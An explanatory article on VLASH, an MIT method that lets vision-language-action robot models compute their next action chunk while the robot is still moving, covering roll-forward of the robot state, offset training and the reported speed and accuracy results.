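# VLASH: the MIT method that lets robots plan their next movements while still moving

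## Why robots run by large AI models pause between movements

VLASH is a method for running the large AI models that control some robots. It lets the model compute the next movements while the robot is still carrying out the previous ones, so the robot doesn't have to stop in between. MIT announced the method on 28 July 2026 in the MIT News article *Making robots faster by helping them think ahead*. The senior researcher is Song Han, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT who also works at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Jiaming Tang, a graduate student at MIT, and Yufei Sun, a student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, share first authorship. Their seven other co-authors work at MIT, NVIDIA, Caltech, UC Berkeley and UC San Diego. NVIDIA, Amazon, a joint MIT-IBM laboratory and the US National Science Foundation helped fund the research.

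The team posted the first version of *VLASH* by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) as a preprint on 30 November 2025, before the announcement. They later replaced it with a revised version that has new experiments and different headline figures. The revision was public by 30 July 2026, because *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times* (McLeod, 2026) had reported its figures by then. Press figures for the gain in reaction speed range from about 11 times to more than 30 times, depending on which experiments the journalist had seen.

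MIT News wrote that the team would present the work at the Intelligent Robots and Systems conference (IROS), one of the main yearly meetings in robotics. Smith (2026), in *What's coming up at #IROS2026?*, listed the conference for 27 September to 1 October in Pittsburgh. It took place, and 王 (2026), in *IROS观察*, covered it for Chinese readers, mostly from the hardware makers' stands and without mentioning VLASH. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public account of the VLASH talk and no final conference version of the paper, so it is unclear whether the talk went ahead. Tang and colleagues offer only the preprint for citation on their project page, and that is the version people discuss.

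VLASH addresses the visible pauses between a robot's movements. Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast* describes the typical motion as "reach, pause, adjust, pause again". According to Tang and colleagues, demonstration videos commonly run at five to ten times the real speed to make the robot look smooth. The pauses come from how people run these models, because of what the models compute and how long that takes.

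### What the model takes in and puts out

The models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a large neural network that takes in current camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the orange cube in the left box", and outputs movements. Robotics papers call the images the observation, written o. Most VLAs also take in the robot state, s, which consists of the robot's joint positions and how far its gripper is open. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text, then train it further to imitate recordings of people steering robots through tasks by remote control.

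The robot's controller works in control steps, commonly 30 or 50 a second, and needs one action at each step. An action is a list of numbers, typically a target position for each joint and a setting for the gripper. The Galaxea R1 Lite, a two-armed robot in the VLASH tests, has seven degrees of freedom in each arm, so each of its actions contains at least fourteen numbers.

A large network runs too slowly to generate a robot's actions one at a time. Tang and colleagues found that one run of π0.5, the VLA they used for most of their tests, took 103 milliseconds with two camera images as input on a laptop with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics processor. At 30 control steps a second, each step lasts 33 milliseconds, so a model that produced one action per run would deliver only one in the time the robot needs three.

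A VLA therefore outputs an **action chunk** in each run, a sequence of H future actions, one for each of the next H control steps. In the team's pick-and-place tests on physical robots, H was 50. Chunks also help the robot commit to one way of moving for a while. For example, people reach around an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and a model that imitates them can waver between the two if it picks every action afresh.

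The robot rarely carries out the whole chunk, because by the last actions the image they were based on would be old, and predictions that far ahead tend to be the least reliable. Whoever sets up the robot therefore chooses an execution horizon, K, the number of actions the robot carries out before it switches to the next chunk. K can be anything up to H, and the choice varies a good deal even within one paper. The first version of *VLASH* has experiments with K = 5, K = 24 and K = 25.

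Running a trained model is called inference. The inference latency, L, is the time one run takes in milliseconds, and the inference delay, Δ (d in some papers), is the same time counted in control steps. With one camera image, π0.5 took 30.4 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, or 1.52 steps at 50 steps a second. On the cheaper RTX 5070, it took 64.1 milliseconds, or 3.21 steps. A controller can only change chunks at a tick, so in practice one rounds Δ up to the next whole number.

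π0.5 itself comes from the American company Physical Intelligence, which released it in 2025 and showed it tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It has roughly three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). That is small beside the models behind chatbots, but it is a lot to work through several times a second on a computer that may have to travel with the robot. It is no longer the company's newest model. A line of successors began with π0.6 in November 2025, the same month in which the first version of the VLASH paper appeared. Researchers go on using π0.5 partly because anyone can download it.

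Two other VLAs are common in this research. SmolVLA, from the AI company Hugging Face, has only about 450 million parameters and suits cheap robot arms and ordinary computers. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 has about three billion parameters and belongs to a family of models for humanoid robots. All of these VLAs output actions in chunks and take a noticeable amount of time to compute each chunk.

### One cycle with the robot waiting

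The simplest way to run a VLA is **synchronous inference**, in which the robot waits while the model computes. In an example with round numbers close to the measured ones, the controller runs at 50 steps a second, so each step lasts 20 milliseconds. The model takes L = 100 milliseconds, or Δ = 5 steps, to produce H = 50 actions, and the robot carries out K = 25 of them.

At 0 milliseconds the cameras take an image and the model starts. The robot stands still because it has no actions to carry out yet. At 100 milliseconds the chunk is ready, and the robot spends the next 500 milliseconds on its first 25 actions while the graphics processor is idle. At 600 milliseconds the robot finishes these actions, the cameras take a new image, and the model starts again. The robot stands still until 700 milliseconds.

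Each cycle therefore lasts 600 milliseconds, and the robot stands still for 100 of them. In a minute of work, it stops a hundred times, for a total of ten seconds. Each stop delays the work by more than the pause itself, because the arm has to brake beforehand and speed up again afterwards.

Under synchronous inference, a robot that uses new images more often also has to stop more often. If it carried out all 50 actions of each chunk, it would stand still for 100 milliseconds in every 1,100, or 9 per cent of the time instead of 17. But it would then move for a full second without using a new image, and couldn't react to anything that moved in the meantime. With a smaller K, the robot carries out fewer actions before each pause, so it uses new images sooner but spends more of its time waiting. Tang and colleagues used K = 5 at 30 steps a second when they timed π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated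 tasks for a robot arm. Five actions take 166 milliseconds and the model takes 103, so a synchronous robot would wait 38 per cent of the time.

### The same cycle without the wait

**Asynchronous inference** uses the processor's idle time to compute the next chunk of actions while the robot carries out the current one. In the example, running the model takes five control steps, so the controller starts the next run when five actions are left. The table compares the two ways of running the model. With both, the robot has to wait at the start because it has no actions until the first chunk is ready.

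| Time (ms) | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Model computes chunk 1; robot stands still | Model computes chunk 1; robot stands still |
| 100–500 | Robot carries out actions 1–20 of chunk 1 | Robot carries out actions 1–20 of chunk 1 |
| 500–600 | Robot carries out actions 21–25 | Robot carries out actions 21–25 while model computes chunk 2 |
| 600–700 | Model computes chunk 2; robot stands still | Robot carries out actions 1–5 of chunk 2 |
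| 700–1,000 | Robot carries out actions 1–15 of chunk 2 | Robot carries out actions 6–20 of chunk 2 |
| 1,000–1,100 | Robot carries out actions 16–20 | Robot carries out actions 21–25 while model computes chunk 3 |
| 1,100–1,200 | Robot carries out actions 21–25 | Robot carries out actions 1–5 of chunk 3 |

After the first tenth of a second, the asynchronous robot never stops. Each cycle lasts 500 milliseconds, only as long as the 25 actions take. The model still runs once per chunk, but at a different time.

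If the controller starts the model n steps before the switch, the robot still has to wait for any part of L that those steps don't cover. In the LIBERO setting, where L is 103 milliseconds and each step takes about 33, a head start of one step leaves a pause of 70 milliseconds. Two steps leave 36, three leave about 3, and four leave none. The head start can't be longer than the chunk the robot is carrying out, so if the model is so slow that Δ exceeds K, the robot will pause whatever the scheduling.

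In the first version of the paper, the team tested VLASH on a physical robot by having π0.5 pick up, stack and sort cubes. With K = 24 at 30 steps a second, each chunk took 800 milliseconds to carry out. A task took 21 seconds on average with synchronous inference and 18.8 seconds with VLASH, which is faster by a factor of 1.12. This is close to the expected factor of about 1.13, since synchronous inference adds roughly 100 milliseconds of waiting to every 800 milliseconds of movement. The doubling of speed in the MIT announcement comes mostly from a separate technique, which merges small movements into larger ones.

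### How plan and movement come apart

The drawback of asynchronous inference is that the robot keeps moving while the model computes. Without this drawback, a few lines of scheduling code would solve the problem.

The model starts at control step t, when it receives the observation o_t and the robot state s_t. It outputs a chunk of actions whose first action is meant for step t, and the part to be executed covers steps t to t+K. But the chunk is ready only Δ steps later, after the robot has carried out Δ more actions from the old chunk, so the robot follows the new one from t+Δ to t+Δ+K. In the example, the plan covers steps t to t+25, but the robot acts on it from t+5 to t+30. Tang and colleagues call this mismatch **prediction-execution misalignment**. Under synchronous inference, the robot does not move between the image and the first action, so its position still fits the plan when the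 plan begins.

The simplest kind of asynchronous inference, called naive asynchronous inference, has two forms, which differ in what the robot does when it switches to a new chunk. In one, the robot carries out the new chunk from its first action, as in the table above. In the other, the controller discards the first Δ actions because their time has passed, and begins with the action for step t+Δ. Papers often don't specify which form they use. Tang and colleagues describe their naive baseline as one that "simply switches chunks as soon as the new one is ready", which fits either form. The difference matters when comparing results across papers, because the two forms fail in different ways.

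Suppose a gripper is sliding towards a cube at 2 millimetres per step. The model starts computing a new chunk of actions when the gripper is at the 100-millimetre mark, so the chunk's target positions are 102, 104, 106 and so on. The chunk is ready five steps later, when the old chunk has brought the gripper to 110. If the robot begins with the first new action, its next target is 102, and the gripper jerks back 8 millimetres within a fiftieth of a second. If the controller discards the first five actions, the next target is 112 and the gripper keeps moving smoothly.

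Discarding works that well only because both chunks contained the same movement. Suppose the new image shows that the cube is nearer than expected, so the new plan slows to 1 millimetre per step and its sixth target is 106. The gripper is already at 110 because it was still following the old, faster plan, so it jerks back by 4 millimetres even though the controller discarded the right number of actions. Such disagreements are common and can arise without new information. Models such as π0.5 generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in a few passes, so two runs on nearly identical images can give different routes to the same cube. Discarding also uses up part of the chunk, so H must be at least K + Δ.

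Some robots take their actions as displacements ("2 millimetres further") rather than as target positions. These robots don't necessarily jerk when they switch to a new plan, but one that begins with the plan's first action will repeat a stretch it has already covered. For example, if the plan is to travel 30 millimetres from the 100 mark to a cube at 130, but the gripper has already reached 110 when it starts the plan, it will end at 140.

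The jump at the switch is the most visible effect of running the model this way. Real-time chunking (RTC), one of the main rival methods, addresses it by making the new chunk fit the actions that the robot is already committed to. But even when the switch is smooth, the plan is out of date. In the example, the image behind the new chunk is 100 milliseconds old when the robot begins the chunk and nearly 600 milliseconds old at the last of the 25 actions, so if the cube was rolling, the robot is heading for a place where the cube used to be.

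The robot also makes no corrections within a chunk. If someone nudges the cube just after the camera has taken its image, none of the 25 actions takes account of it. This happens with both synchronous and asynchronous inference, because it results from executing actions in chunks. The remedy is to start new runs more often, which asynchronous inference makes practical. Because the robot doesn't pause, K can be cut to 5 in the example, with a new run starting every 100 milliseconds. A synchronous robot with K = 5 would stand still half the time. However, the smaller K means five times as many switches between chunks, and each switch can cause a jump. The misalignment therefore matters most to people who want a robot to react quickly, who also stand to gain the most from asynchronous inference.

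In the first version of the VLASH paper, the harm done by the misalignment depends heavily on the task. On Kinetix, a set of fast simulated tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing, each chunk had only eight actions. With a delay of four steps, naive asynchronous inference succeeded in 51.2 per cent of attempts, averaged over twelve tasks with 1,024 attempts each. VLASH succeeded in 81.7 per cent under the same delay, so task difficulty does not explain most of the naive method's failures.

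The results were quite different with the physical robots, which handled cubes. The delay was also four steps, but the robot carried out 24 actions from each chunk, and nothing in the scene moved on its own. Naive asynchronous inference scored 89.7 per cent of the available points, against 83 per cent for synchronous inference. With 16 attempts per task for each method, that gap is too small to show that the naive method is better. Still, there is no sign that the misalignment reduced success rates on slow tasks, although the scoring, which gave points for picking up a cube and finishing the job, would not reflect jerky movements that still succeeded.

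In the example, both the synchronous and the asynchronous robot start each chunk of actions on an image that is 100 milliseconds old. If a ball is rolling across the table, both have the same outdated view of it. With asynchronous inference, however, the robot itself has also moved since the image was taken. Unlike the ball's movement, the robot's is largely known in advance, because the controller already holds the five actions that the robot will carry out while the model computes. VLASH uses these actions to estimate where the robot will be at the switch to the new chunk, and gives the model that position instead of the current one.

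## Predicting where the robot will be when its next movements begin

The controller can predict how the robot will move during the delay, but not how the scene will change. VLASH therefore gives the model the latest camera image, o_t, and an estimate of the robot's state at step t+Δ. Naive asynchronous inference uses the image and robot state from step t. The core of VLASH is the calculation of that estimate, which Tang and colleagues describe as rolling the state forward (**state roll-forward**). VLASH predicts only the robot's future state, although MIT News wrote that it also predicts the environment's.

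The team compares this with human movement. People react to what they saw a moment ago, because sight takes time to process, but they use their current sense of their own body to anticipate where they will be when a movement takes effect. The analogy makes the idea easy to grasp but doesn't show that a neural network can do the same.

### The formulas, worked through for one joint

The formula depends on what the robot's actions mean. If each action is a change of position, the estimate is the present state plus all the changes still to come before the switch:

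ŝ_(t+Δ) = s_t + a_t + a_(t+1) + … + a_(t+Δ−1)

The hat on ŝ marks an estimate. If each action is a target position, there is nothing to add up, because the last target before the switch is itself the estimate:

ŝ_(t+Δ) = a_(t+Δ−1)

Suppose a joint is at 10.0 degrees when the model starts, and the robot has two actions left, +1.5 and +1.0 degrees. The estimate is 10.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 12.5 degrees. On a robot that takes target positions, the same two actions would be 11.5 and 12.5, and the controller would use 12.5 as the estimate.

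Suppose the new chunk consists of target positions that move the joint forward 1 degree per step. The table shows the joint's position when the model plans from the present 10.0 degrees and when it plans from the estimated 12.5. In both cases the robot begins with the chunk's first action.

| Control step | Chunk planned from 10.0° | Chunk planned from 12.5° |
|---|---|---|
| t (model starts) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
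| t+1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| t+2 (switch) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| t+3 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| t+4 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| t+5 | 13.0 | 15.5 |

The chunk planned from 10.0 moves the joint back by 1.5 degrees in a single step. At 50 steps a second, the joint would have to change almost instantly from moving forwards at 50 degrees a second to moving backwards at 75. Three steps after the switch, it would be only half a degree ahead of where it was at the switch.

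Jumps on physical robots can be far bigger. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, ran π0.5 on a two-armed robot that folded T-shirts. Under naive asynchronous inference, one joint jumped about 46 degrees, from −1.0 to −1.8 radians. They also measured how far the new chunk's commands at each switch differed from the old chunk's commands for the same moment. For that joint, the average gap was 0.154 radians (8.8 degrees) with the naive method and 0.017 radians (1.0 degree) with VLASH. Roll-forward may not explain the whole difference, because VLASH also involves extra training, and the team ran the model twice a second for VLASH but once a second for the naive method.

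### One cycle of the running loop

The steps below are for a robot that takes 50 actions a second and carries out K = 25 actions from each chunk.

1. Before the robot starts work, the operator measures how long the model takes. With one camera image and an RTX 4090, π0.5 took 32.3 milliseconds in the optimised setup that Tang and colleagues used for their revised version.
2. The operator sets the offset Δ to the smallest number of steps that lasts longer than the measured time. One step lasts 20 milliseconds and two last 40, so Δ = 2.
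3. When the robot has two of its 25 actions left, the controller takes a camera image and reads the joint positions.
4. The controller rolls the state forward through those two actions, which takes the joint in the example from 10.0 to 12.5 degrees.
5. The model computes a new chunk from the image, the instruction and the estimated state, while the robot carries out the two actions.
6. The chunk is ready after about 32 milliseconds. The controller holds it for the remaining 8, then switches, and the robot carries out the new chunk from its first action.

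The loop then returns to step 3.

With VLASH, the robot starts each new chunk from its first action, which differs from common practice. In *VLALagBench*, a benchmark for the effects of delay, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the robot skip the first Δ actions of each new chunk. A VLASH chunk already begins at the switch, so the robot has nothing to skip and can use all H actions if it needs them.

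The loop above starts the model as late as possible, a schedule that Wen and colleagues call lazy. Under their continuous schedule, the controller starts a new run as soon as the last one finishes, so the graphics processor is never idle. Tang and colleagues use this schedule when the robot has to react quickly. The robot carries out only about Δ actions from each chunk, and the controller uses the same formula to roll the state forward through the first actions of the chunk that has just begun.

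The measurement in step 1 has to cover everything between the camera image and the moment the new chunk is ready to use. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports these delays for π0.5 controlling a two-armed robot. The model took about 99 milliseconds, the local network connecting the robot to the machine running the model added about 40, and data processing and logging added another 30, for a total of about 170 milliseconds. At 30 steps a second, VLASH's rule turns that total into an offset of six steps. An operator who timed only the model would roll the state forward by just three.

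Jiang and colleagues round down, so they count the same 170 milliseconds as a delay of five steps. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, also rounds down. A delay of five steps in either paper can therefore correspond to an offset of six in VLASH.

Roll-forward adds almost no computation while the robot is running, and the extra work in VLASH is done earlier, in training. For a robot with 14 joints and an offset of five steps, the sum takes 70 additions. If the actions are target positions, the controller only has to copy one action. The model still receives one image input and one state of the usual size, and still runs once per chunk. Agouzoul put the computation for one SmolVLA chunk at 551 billion arithmetic operations, both for naive asynchronous inference and for VLASH, so 70 more would make no measurable difference.

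### What has to hold for the estimate to be right

Adding actions to the state makes sense only if the two are in compatible quantities. For example, a joint angle plus a change in that angle is a new joint angle. In LIBERO, the set of simulated arm tasks, the state has nine numbers, which describe the gripper's position, orientation and opening. An action has seven, which give the gripper's velocity and a command to open or close. Agouzoul concluded that one can't simply add these actions to the state, and followed the VLASH team's code in using true future states for LIBERO instead of estimates.

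Orientation causes a similar problem even when the numbers match. Turns of a single joint can be added, but turns about different axes can't, because the result depends on their order. A book tipped forwards a quarter turn and then spun a quarter turn on the table ends up facing a different way than one spun first and then tipped. Software that describes the gripper by its orientation in space has to apply the turns one after another, as Jiang and colleagues do.

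When a robot's actions are velocities, the controller can estimate each movement by multiplying the velocity by the length of a step, so 50 degrees a second for 20 milliseconds counts as 1 degree. The result is approximate because a joint needs time to reach a new speed. Estimating movement from torques is harder because the same torque moves an empty arm further than a loaded one, so the controller needs a model of the arm's mass, friction and load. Agouzoul describes roll-forward as approximate for both kinds of control.

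Tang and colleagues faced this problem in Kinetix, the set of fast simulated tasks, where actions are forces and torques. They ran a copy of the simulator ahead with the planned actions and read the future state from it. The copy had its own random disturbances, so the estimate wasn't perfect, but a simulator with the same physics as the task still predicts much better than anything most physical robots could have. VLASH's good results on Kinetix therefore don't show how well a simple sum would work on a torque-controlled arm.

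Even with position control, the arm has to follow its commands closely. Wu and colleagues measured two delays on their robot that were unrelated to the model. Joint readings reached the computer 26.4 milliseconds late on average, and the arm lagged each command by another 15.3 milliseconds. For a joint turning at a steady 50 degrees a second, the sum of displacements would fall about 1.3 degrees short because it starts from an old reading, and the last target position would be about 0.8 degrees ahead of the lagging arm. Both errors are smaller than the 2.5 degrees that roll-forward corrects in the worked example, but not negligible. Jiang and colleagues also found that commanded and actual motion diverge over the delay, and trained a small network to correct the estimate.

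Contact can make the error much larger. If a gripper is pressing on a table and the remaining actions would move it 10 millimetres further down, the estimate puts it 10 millimetres inside the table. An ordinary grasp can cause a similar error. If the controller commands the gripper to close to 20 millimetres around a cube that is 40 millimetres wide, the fingers stop at 40, but the estimate puts them at 20, where they would be if the gripper had missed the cube. VLASH picked up cubes reliably in Tang and colleagues' tests, so the problem is evidently manageable.

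If the cube slips out of the fingers during the delay, even a correct estimate may not help, because the arm goes where the controller predicted but without the cube. The robot state doesn't include the cube's position, so the model can't account for the slip until a later image shows it.

### When the delay varies

The operator chooses the offset in advance, but real delays vary. Agouzoul lists the scheduling of work on the graphics processor, irregular network delays and the complexity of the input as causes, and notes that his comparison of methods doesn't cover this variation because it used fixed delays. Delays also depend on the computer's power setting. In *EagleVLA*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed π0.5 on a Jetson Orin, a low-power computer that a robot can carry. One run took 1.4 seconds in a 50-watt mode and 2.3 seconds in a 30-watt mode, or 43 and 69 steps at 30 steps a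 second. In the slower mode, the robot would finish a chunk of 50 actions before the next chunk was ready and have to wait.

A run that finishes early does no harm, since the controller holds the chunk until the switch. If the run finishes late and the robot has stopped at the predicted position, it loses time, but the new chunk still fits. If the robot instead carries on with spare actions from the old chunk, it moves past the predicted position. In the worked example, if it continued at 1 degree per step and the chunk came two steps late, the joint would be at 14.5 degrees and the first new target at 13.5, so the backward jerk would return.

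Choosing a larger offset, the usual approach in control theory, makes late runs rarer. *Robustness of Prediction Based Delay Compensation for Nonlinear Systems* (2011) describes predicting the state ahead by an upper bound on the delay. The method also requires the prediction to use exactly the commands that the machine will receive. In VLASH, if a safety limit shortens an action or other software smooths it, the controller therefore has to use the altered action in the sum. But with a larger offset, the image is older at the switch and the estimate has more time to become inaccurate.

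*CoRe-VLA* (2026) avoids the need to know the delay in advance. The controller records the joint positions while the model computes, then finds the part of the new chunk that best matches the recorded movement and resumes just after that part. This can handle a late chunk, but the model still plans from the old state, so the new chunk may not contain a good match.

### An older idea from control engineering

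Engineers have compensated for delays by predicting the state since long before VLAs. *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design for Nonlinear Integro-Differential Equations with State-dependent Input Delays* (2026) dates the Smith predictor, a method for stable linear systems in which commands take effect after a delay, to the late 1950s. Zvi Artstein later extended the approach to systems that would be unstable without control. A recent robotic version, in *Learning-based Delay Compensation for Enhanced Control of Assistive Soft Robots* (2025), adds to the robot's present pose a learned estimate of what the commands already on their way will do. VLASH has the same structure but uses a plain sum instead of the learned estimate.

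The closest precedent is in model predictive control, where a computer repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan a machine's next movements. Solving takes time, as running a VLA does. *NLOptControl* (2020), a software package for such problems, can handle this delay in nearly the same way as VLASH, by starting each calculation from the state it predicts for the moment when the calculation will end. It bases the planning interval on an upper limit for the solving time.

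So the prediction itself predates VLASH, although MIT News presents it as the researchers' key insight. The new difficulty is getting a VLA to use it. An optimiser calculates directly from whatever starting state it receives, but a VLA has learned from recordings in which the image and the robot state belong to the same moment. Tang and colleagues found that supplying a later state was not enough without offset training, which teaches the model to plan from an image and a later robot state.

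## Training the model to use the predicted position

A better estimate of the robot's state helps little if the model barely uses it. In the worked example, the camera image shows the joint at 10.0 degrees and the controller supplies 12.5 as the state. A model that plans mainly from the image will still start its chunk near 10.0, and the backward jerk will remain. Tang and colleagues concluded that current VLAs rely largely on images and underuse the robot state. They therefore changed fine-tuning, the last stage of training, in which a developer adapts a ready-made VLA to particular tasks.

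### How little the state matters to these models

The evidence for this neglect in the first version of the paper is a comparison on LIBERO. The team fine-tuned π0.5 once with the robot state as an input and once without it, and tested both models with synchronous inference. The model without the state succeeded in 97.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 96.8 per cent for the model with it. The model without the state did better on three of LIBERO's four task groups, by up to 1.9 points, and the two models tied on the fourth at 99.6 per cent.

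The difference is only 0.9 points. *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a paper on generating actions in a single pass, reports 500 attempts for each LIBERO group. If Tang and colleagues ran about as many, the difference is about 18 attempts in 2,000, which could be chance. The result is good evidence that π0.5 gains little from the state on LIBERO, but weak evidence that the state hurts performance. A more direct test would give an ordinarily fine-tuned π0.5 a later state and measure how far its actions shift.

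Models probably neglect the state because the cameras already show the arm. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which introduces another VLA, reports a similar comparison on simulated tasks from RoboTwin-2.0. Without the state, the model succeeded in 88.7 per cent of attempts on the easy setting and 87.4 per cent on the hard one. Adding the state raised these figures by at most 0.7 and 1.3 points, wherever in the network it entered. The paper attributes the small gains to the multiple camera views and to the model's use of displacements as actions. An instruction such as "10 millimetres to the left" is the same wherever the arm is.

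Other models do depend on the state, even on LIBERO. Without it, the small model in *Let It Be Simple* succeeded in only 18.2 per cent of attempts on one group of tasks and 2.0 per cent on the group with the longest tasks, even though *Let It Be Simple* also describes the arm's position on LIBERO as largely recoverable from the images, because the scenes are fixed. The model without the state had matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full version, and its failures appeared only when it controlled the robot.

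π0.5 only partly neglects the robot's state. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model for 45 simulated kitchen tasks and tested each task 50 times. It succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time on average without the state and 57.7 per cent with the state written into the prompt as text, which is how π0.5 normally receives it. The 95 per cent interval for the gain was 0.2 to 6.1 points. On pick-and-place tasks, the gain was 7 points. The state in these tests included the position of the robot's wheeled base, which may be harder to read from camera images than the position of an arm on a fixed table.

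A model can score a few points higher when given the state and still not work with VLASH. In VLASH, the estimated state and the image give different positions for the arm, and the model has to plan from the state. In ordinary training the two always match, so the model doesn't learn which to use when they differ.

### Pairing an image with a later state

A recording of a person steering a robot holds an image, a robot state and an action for every control step. Ordinary fine-tuning takes all three from the same moment. The model receives o_t and s_t and learns to output the actions from a_t to a_(t+H−1). **Offset training** builds each example differently:

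1. Choose a control step t in the recording and take the image o_t, along with the instruction.
2. Draw a random offset δ, a whole number of steps from 0 up to a chosen maximum, Δmax.
3. Take the robot state from δ steps later, s_(t+δ).
4. Take the H actions that begin at that later step, a_(t+δ) to a_(t+δ+H−1), as the correct output.
5. Train the model to produce those actions from the image and the later state.

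Suppose in one recording a gripper slides towards a cube at the 110-millimetre mark and slows as it gets close. At successive steps from t onwards, the gripper is at 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 109 and 110 millimetres, and then it stays there. The actions are target positions. Offsets of 0, 2 and 4 turn a single image into three examples.

| Offset δ | Gripper in the image (mm) | State given to the model (mm) | First four correct actions (mm) |
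|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 102, 104, 106, 108 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 106, 108, 109, 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 108 | 109, 110, 110, 110 |

A model that used only the image would have the same input in all three rows, but the correct output is different in each. If it predicted the average first target, 105.7 millimetres, it would overshoot by 3.7 millimetres in the first row and fall short by 3.3 in the third. Only the state distinguishes the rows, so the model can't reduce its error to zero without using it.

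For robots that take displacements, the training pushes the model less strongly to use the state. The correct actions in the table would begin +2, +2, +2, +2 in the first row, +2, +2, +1, +1 in the second and +1, +1, 0, 0 in the third. These differ only because the gripper is slowing down. On a steady stretch, every offset would have the same correct actions, and the model could still predict them without using the state. It has to learn to use the state from moments when the movement changes, such as braking, turning or closing the gripper.

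Tang and colleagues train on a range of offsets because the same model may run on different computers. For example, the delays on the RTX 5090 and the slower RTX 5070 round up to offsets of two and four. An offset of zero covers synchronous inference, so one fine-tuned model can handle all three cases. But the range has to suit the robot. Agouzoul found that a larger maximum offset helps at long delays but reduces accuracy at short ones.

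Varying the offset also helps keep the model from ignoring the state. With a constant offset of four, each image would again have a single correct chunk, and the model could learn to guess from the image alone what the person steering the robot would do four steps later. That guess would often be close, but it would ignore the actions the robot was actually set to carry out.

Training still differs from use in that the later state in a recording is where the arm really went, while the controller can supply only an estimate. If someone moves the cube just after step t and the person steering the robot swerves to follow it, the later state reflects the swerve. The model could learn to infer from this where the cube went, but an estimate made from the old chunk will never contain that information. At 30 steps a second, an offset of three steps lasts 100 milliseconds, which is less time than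 people need to react to what they see, so the effect should be negligible. It could matter with the far longer delays of a low-power computer such as the Jetson Orin.

Offset training leaves the network and the rest of the fine-tuning procedure unchanged. People who deploy a large VLA nearly always fine-tune it on recordings of their own task, so offset training replaces a stage they would have run anyway. In this basic form, it also adds no computation. Agouzoul estimated that fine-tuning SmolVLA for 5,000 steps takes the same amount of computation with offsets as without them. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes a rival method that also changes the training, but gives the model all the committed actions instead of a single later state.

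### Processing the image once for several offsets

The plain form wastes computation when each image is used with several offsets, because the network has to process the same image again for each one. Images make up most of the input, which a VLA handles as tokens, small pieces such as a patch of an image or a fragment of a word. In the revised version of the paper, a training example for π0.5 with one offset has about 650 tokens, of which roughly 50 are for the state and its action chunk and about 600 are for the images and the instruction.

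The team's more efficient form puts the image and instruction into the sequence once, followed by several branches, each containing a later state and the actions that follow it. With five offsets, the sequence grows from about 650 tokens to about 850, an increase of 31 per cent, whereas five separate examples would take 3,250 tokens. The first version of the paper gave about 700 tokens for the images and instruction and an increase of around 20 per cent, although its own figures imply 27 per cent.

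Packing the branches together would cause two problems without other changes. The first comes from attention, the operation by which each token draws information from other tokens. During training, a model like π0.5 receives the correct actions mixed with random noise and learns to remove the noise. With H = 50, the chunks for offsets 0 and 1 share 49 actions, so if one branch could draw on another, the model could compare two noisy copies of the same actions. It would never have that help when controlling a robot.

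A mask prevents this by limiting which tokens can use information from which others. The image and instruction tokens can use information from one another. The tokens in a branch can use information from the image, the instruction and their own branch, but not from other branches. Each branch therefore produces the same result as it would in a separate example.

The second problem is how to number the tokens, since the network receives a number for each token's place in the sequence. Suppose the image and instruction occupy places 0 to 599 and each branch has 50 tokens. Ordinary numbering would start the first branch at 600, the second at 650 and the fifth at 800. But when the model controls a robot, there is only one branch, and it always starts at 600. Tang and colleagues therefore start the numbering of every branch at the same place, immediately after the image and instruction.

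### What the shared image saves

The team compared this form with ordinary fine-tuning by training π0.5 for LIBERO on four H100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre processors. Ordinary fine-tuning used 16 examples per processor in each training step. VLASH paired each image with four offsets, from 0 to 3, so four images per processor also gave 16 examples. A step took 421 milliseconds with ordinary fine-tuning and 129 with VLASH, which is 3.26 times faster.

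The token counts give almost exactly the same ratio. Sixteen separate examples of 650 tokens total 10,400 tokens, which is 3.25 times the 3,200 in four sequences of 800 (600 for the image and instruction, plus four branches of 50). The match is partly luck, because computing time doesn't depend only on the number of tokens, but it indicates that the saving comes from processing fewer images.

The steps are faster, but the model needs more of them. The table shows the success rates Tang and colleagues measured with synchronous inference and the training time implied by their figures for a single step.

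| Training steps | Ordinary: time | Ordinary: success | VLASH: time | VLASH: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70 min | 94.1% | 22 min | 87.1% |
| 20,000 | 140 min | 97.1% | 43 min | 94.4% |
| 30,000 | 210 min | 96.8% | 65 min | 96.6% |

VLASH reaches about 94 per cent accuracy in 43 minutes of fine-tuning, 1.6 times faster than ordinary fine-tuning, which takes 70. At the highest accuracy, the speedup depends on when the ordinary run is stopped. After 30,000 steps, the two methods are 0.2 points apart and VLASH is 3.26 times faster. But the ordinary run had already reached 97.1 per cent after 20,000 steps and did not improve in the last 70 minutes. Compared with that point, VLASH is 2.2 times faster and ends half a point lower. Overall, VLASH takes about half the time to reach similar accuracy.

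Slower progress per step is to be expected. Across the four processors, each VLASH step uses 16 different images, compared with 64 in ordinary fine-tuning, and the four examples made from each image are nearly the same. With H = 50, the chunks for offsets 0 and 3, the furthest apart, still share 47 actions. The model also has more to learn, because it must handle images and states that don't match. How much each factor contributes is unclear without a third run that uses offsets but not shared images.

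MIT News wrote that the method "accelerated training fivefold", but none of the measured times shows a fivefold speedup. The figure probably comes from the example with five offsets, where one pass through the network covers five training examples instead of one, but also takes longer. Based on the token count, five offsets would make training about 3.8 times faster per example, before accounting for the extra steps.

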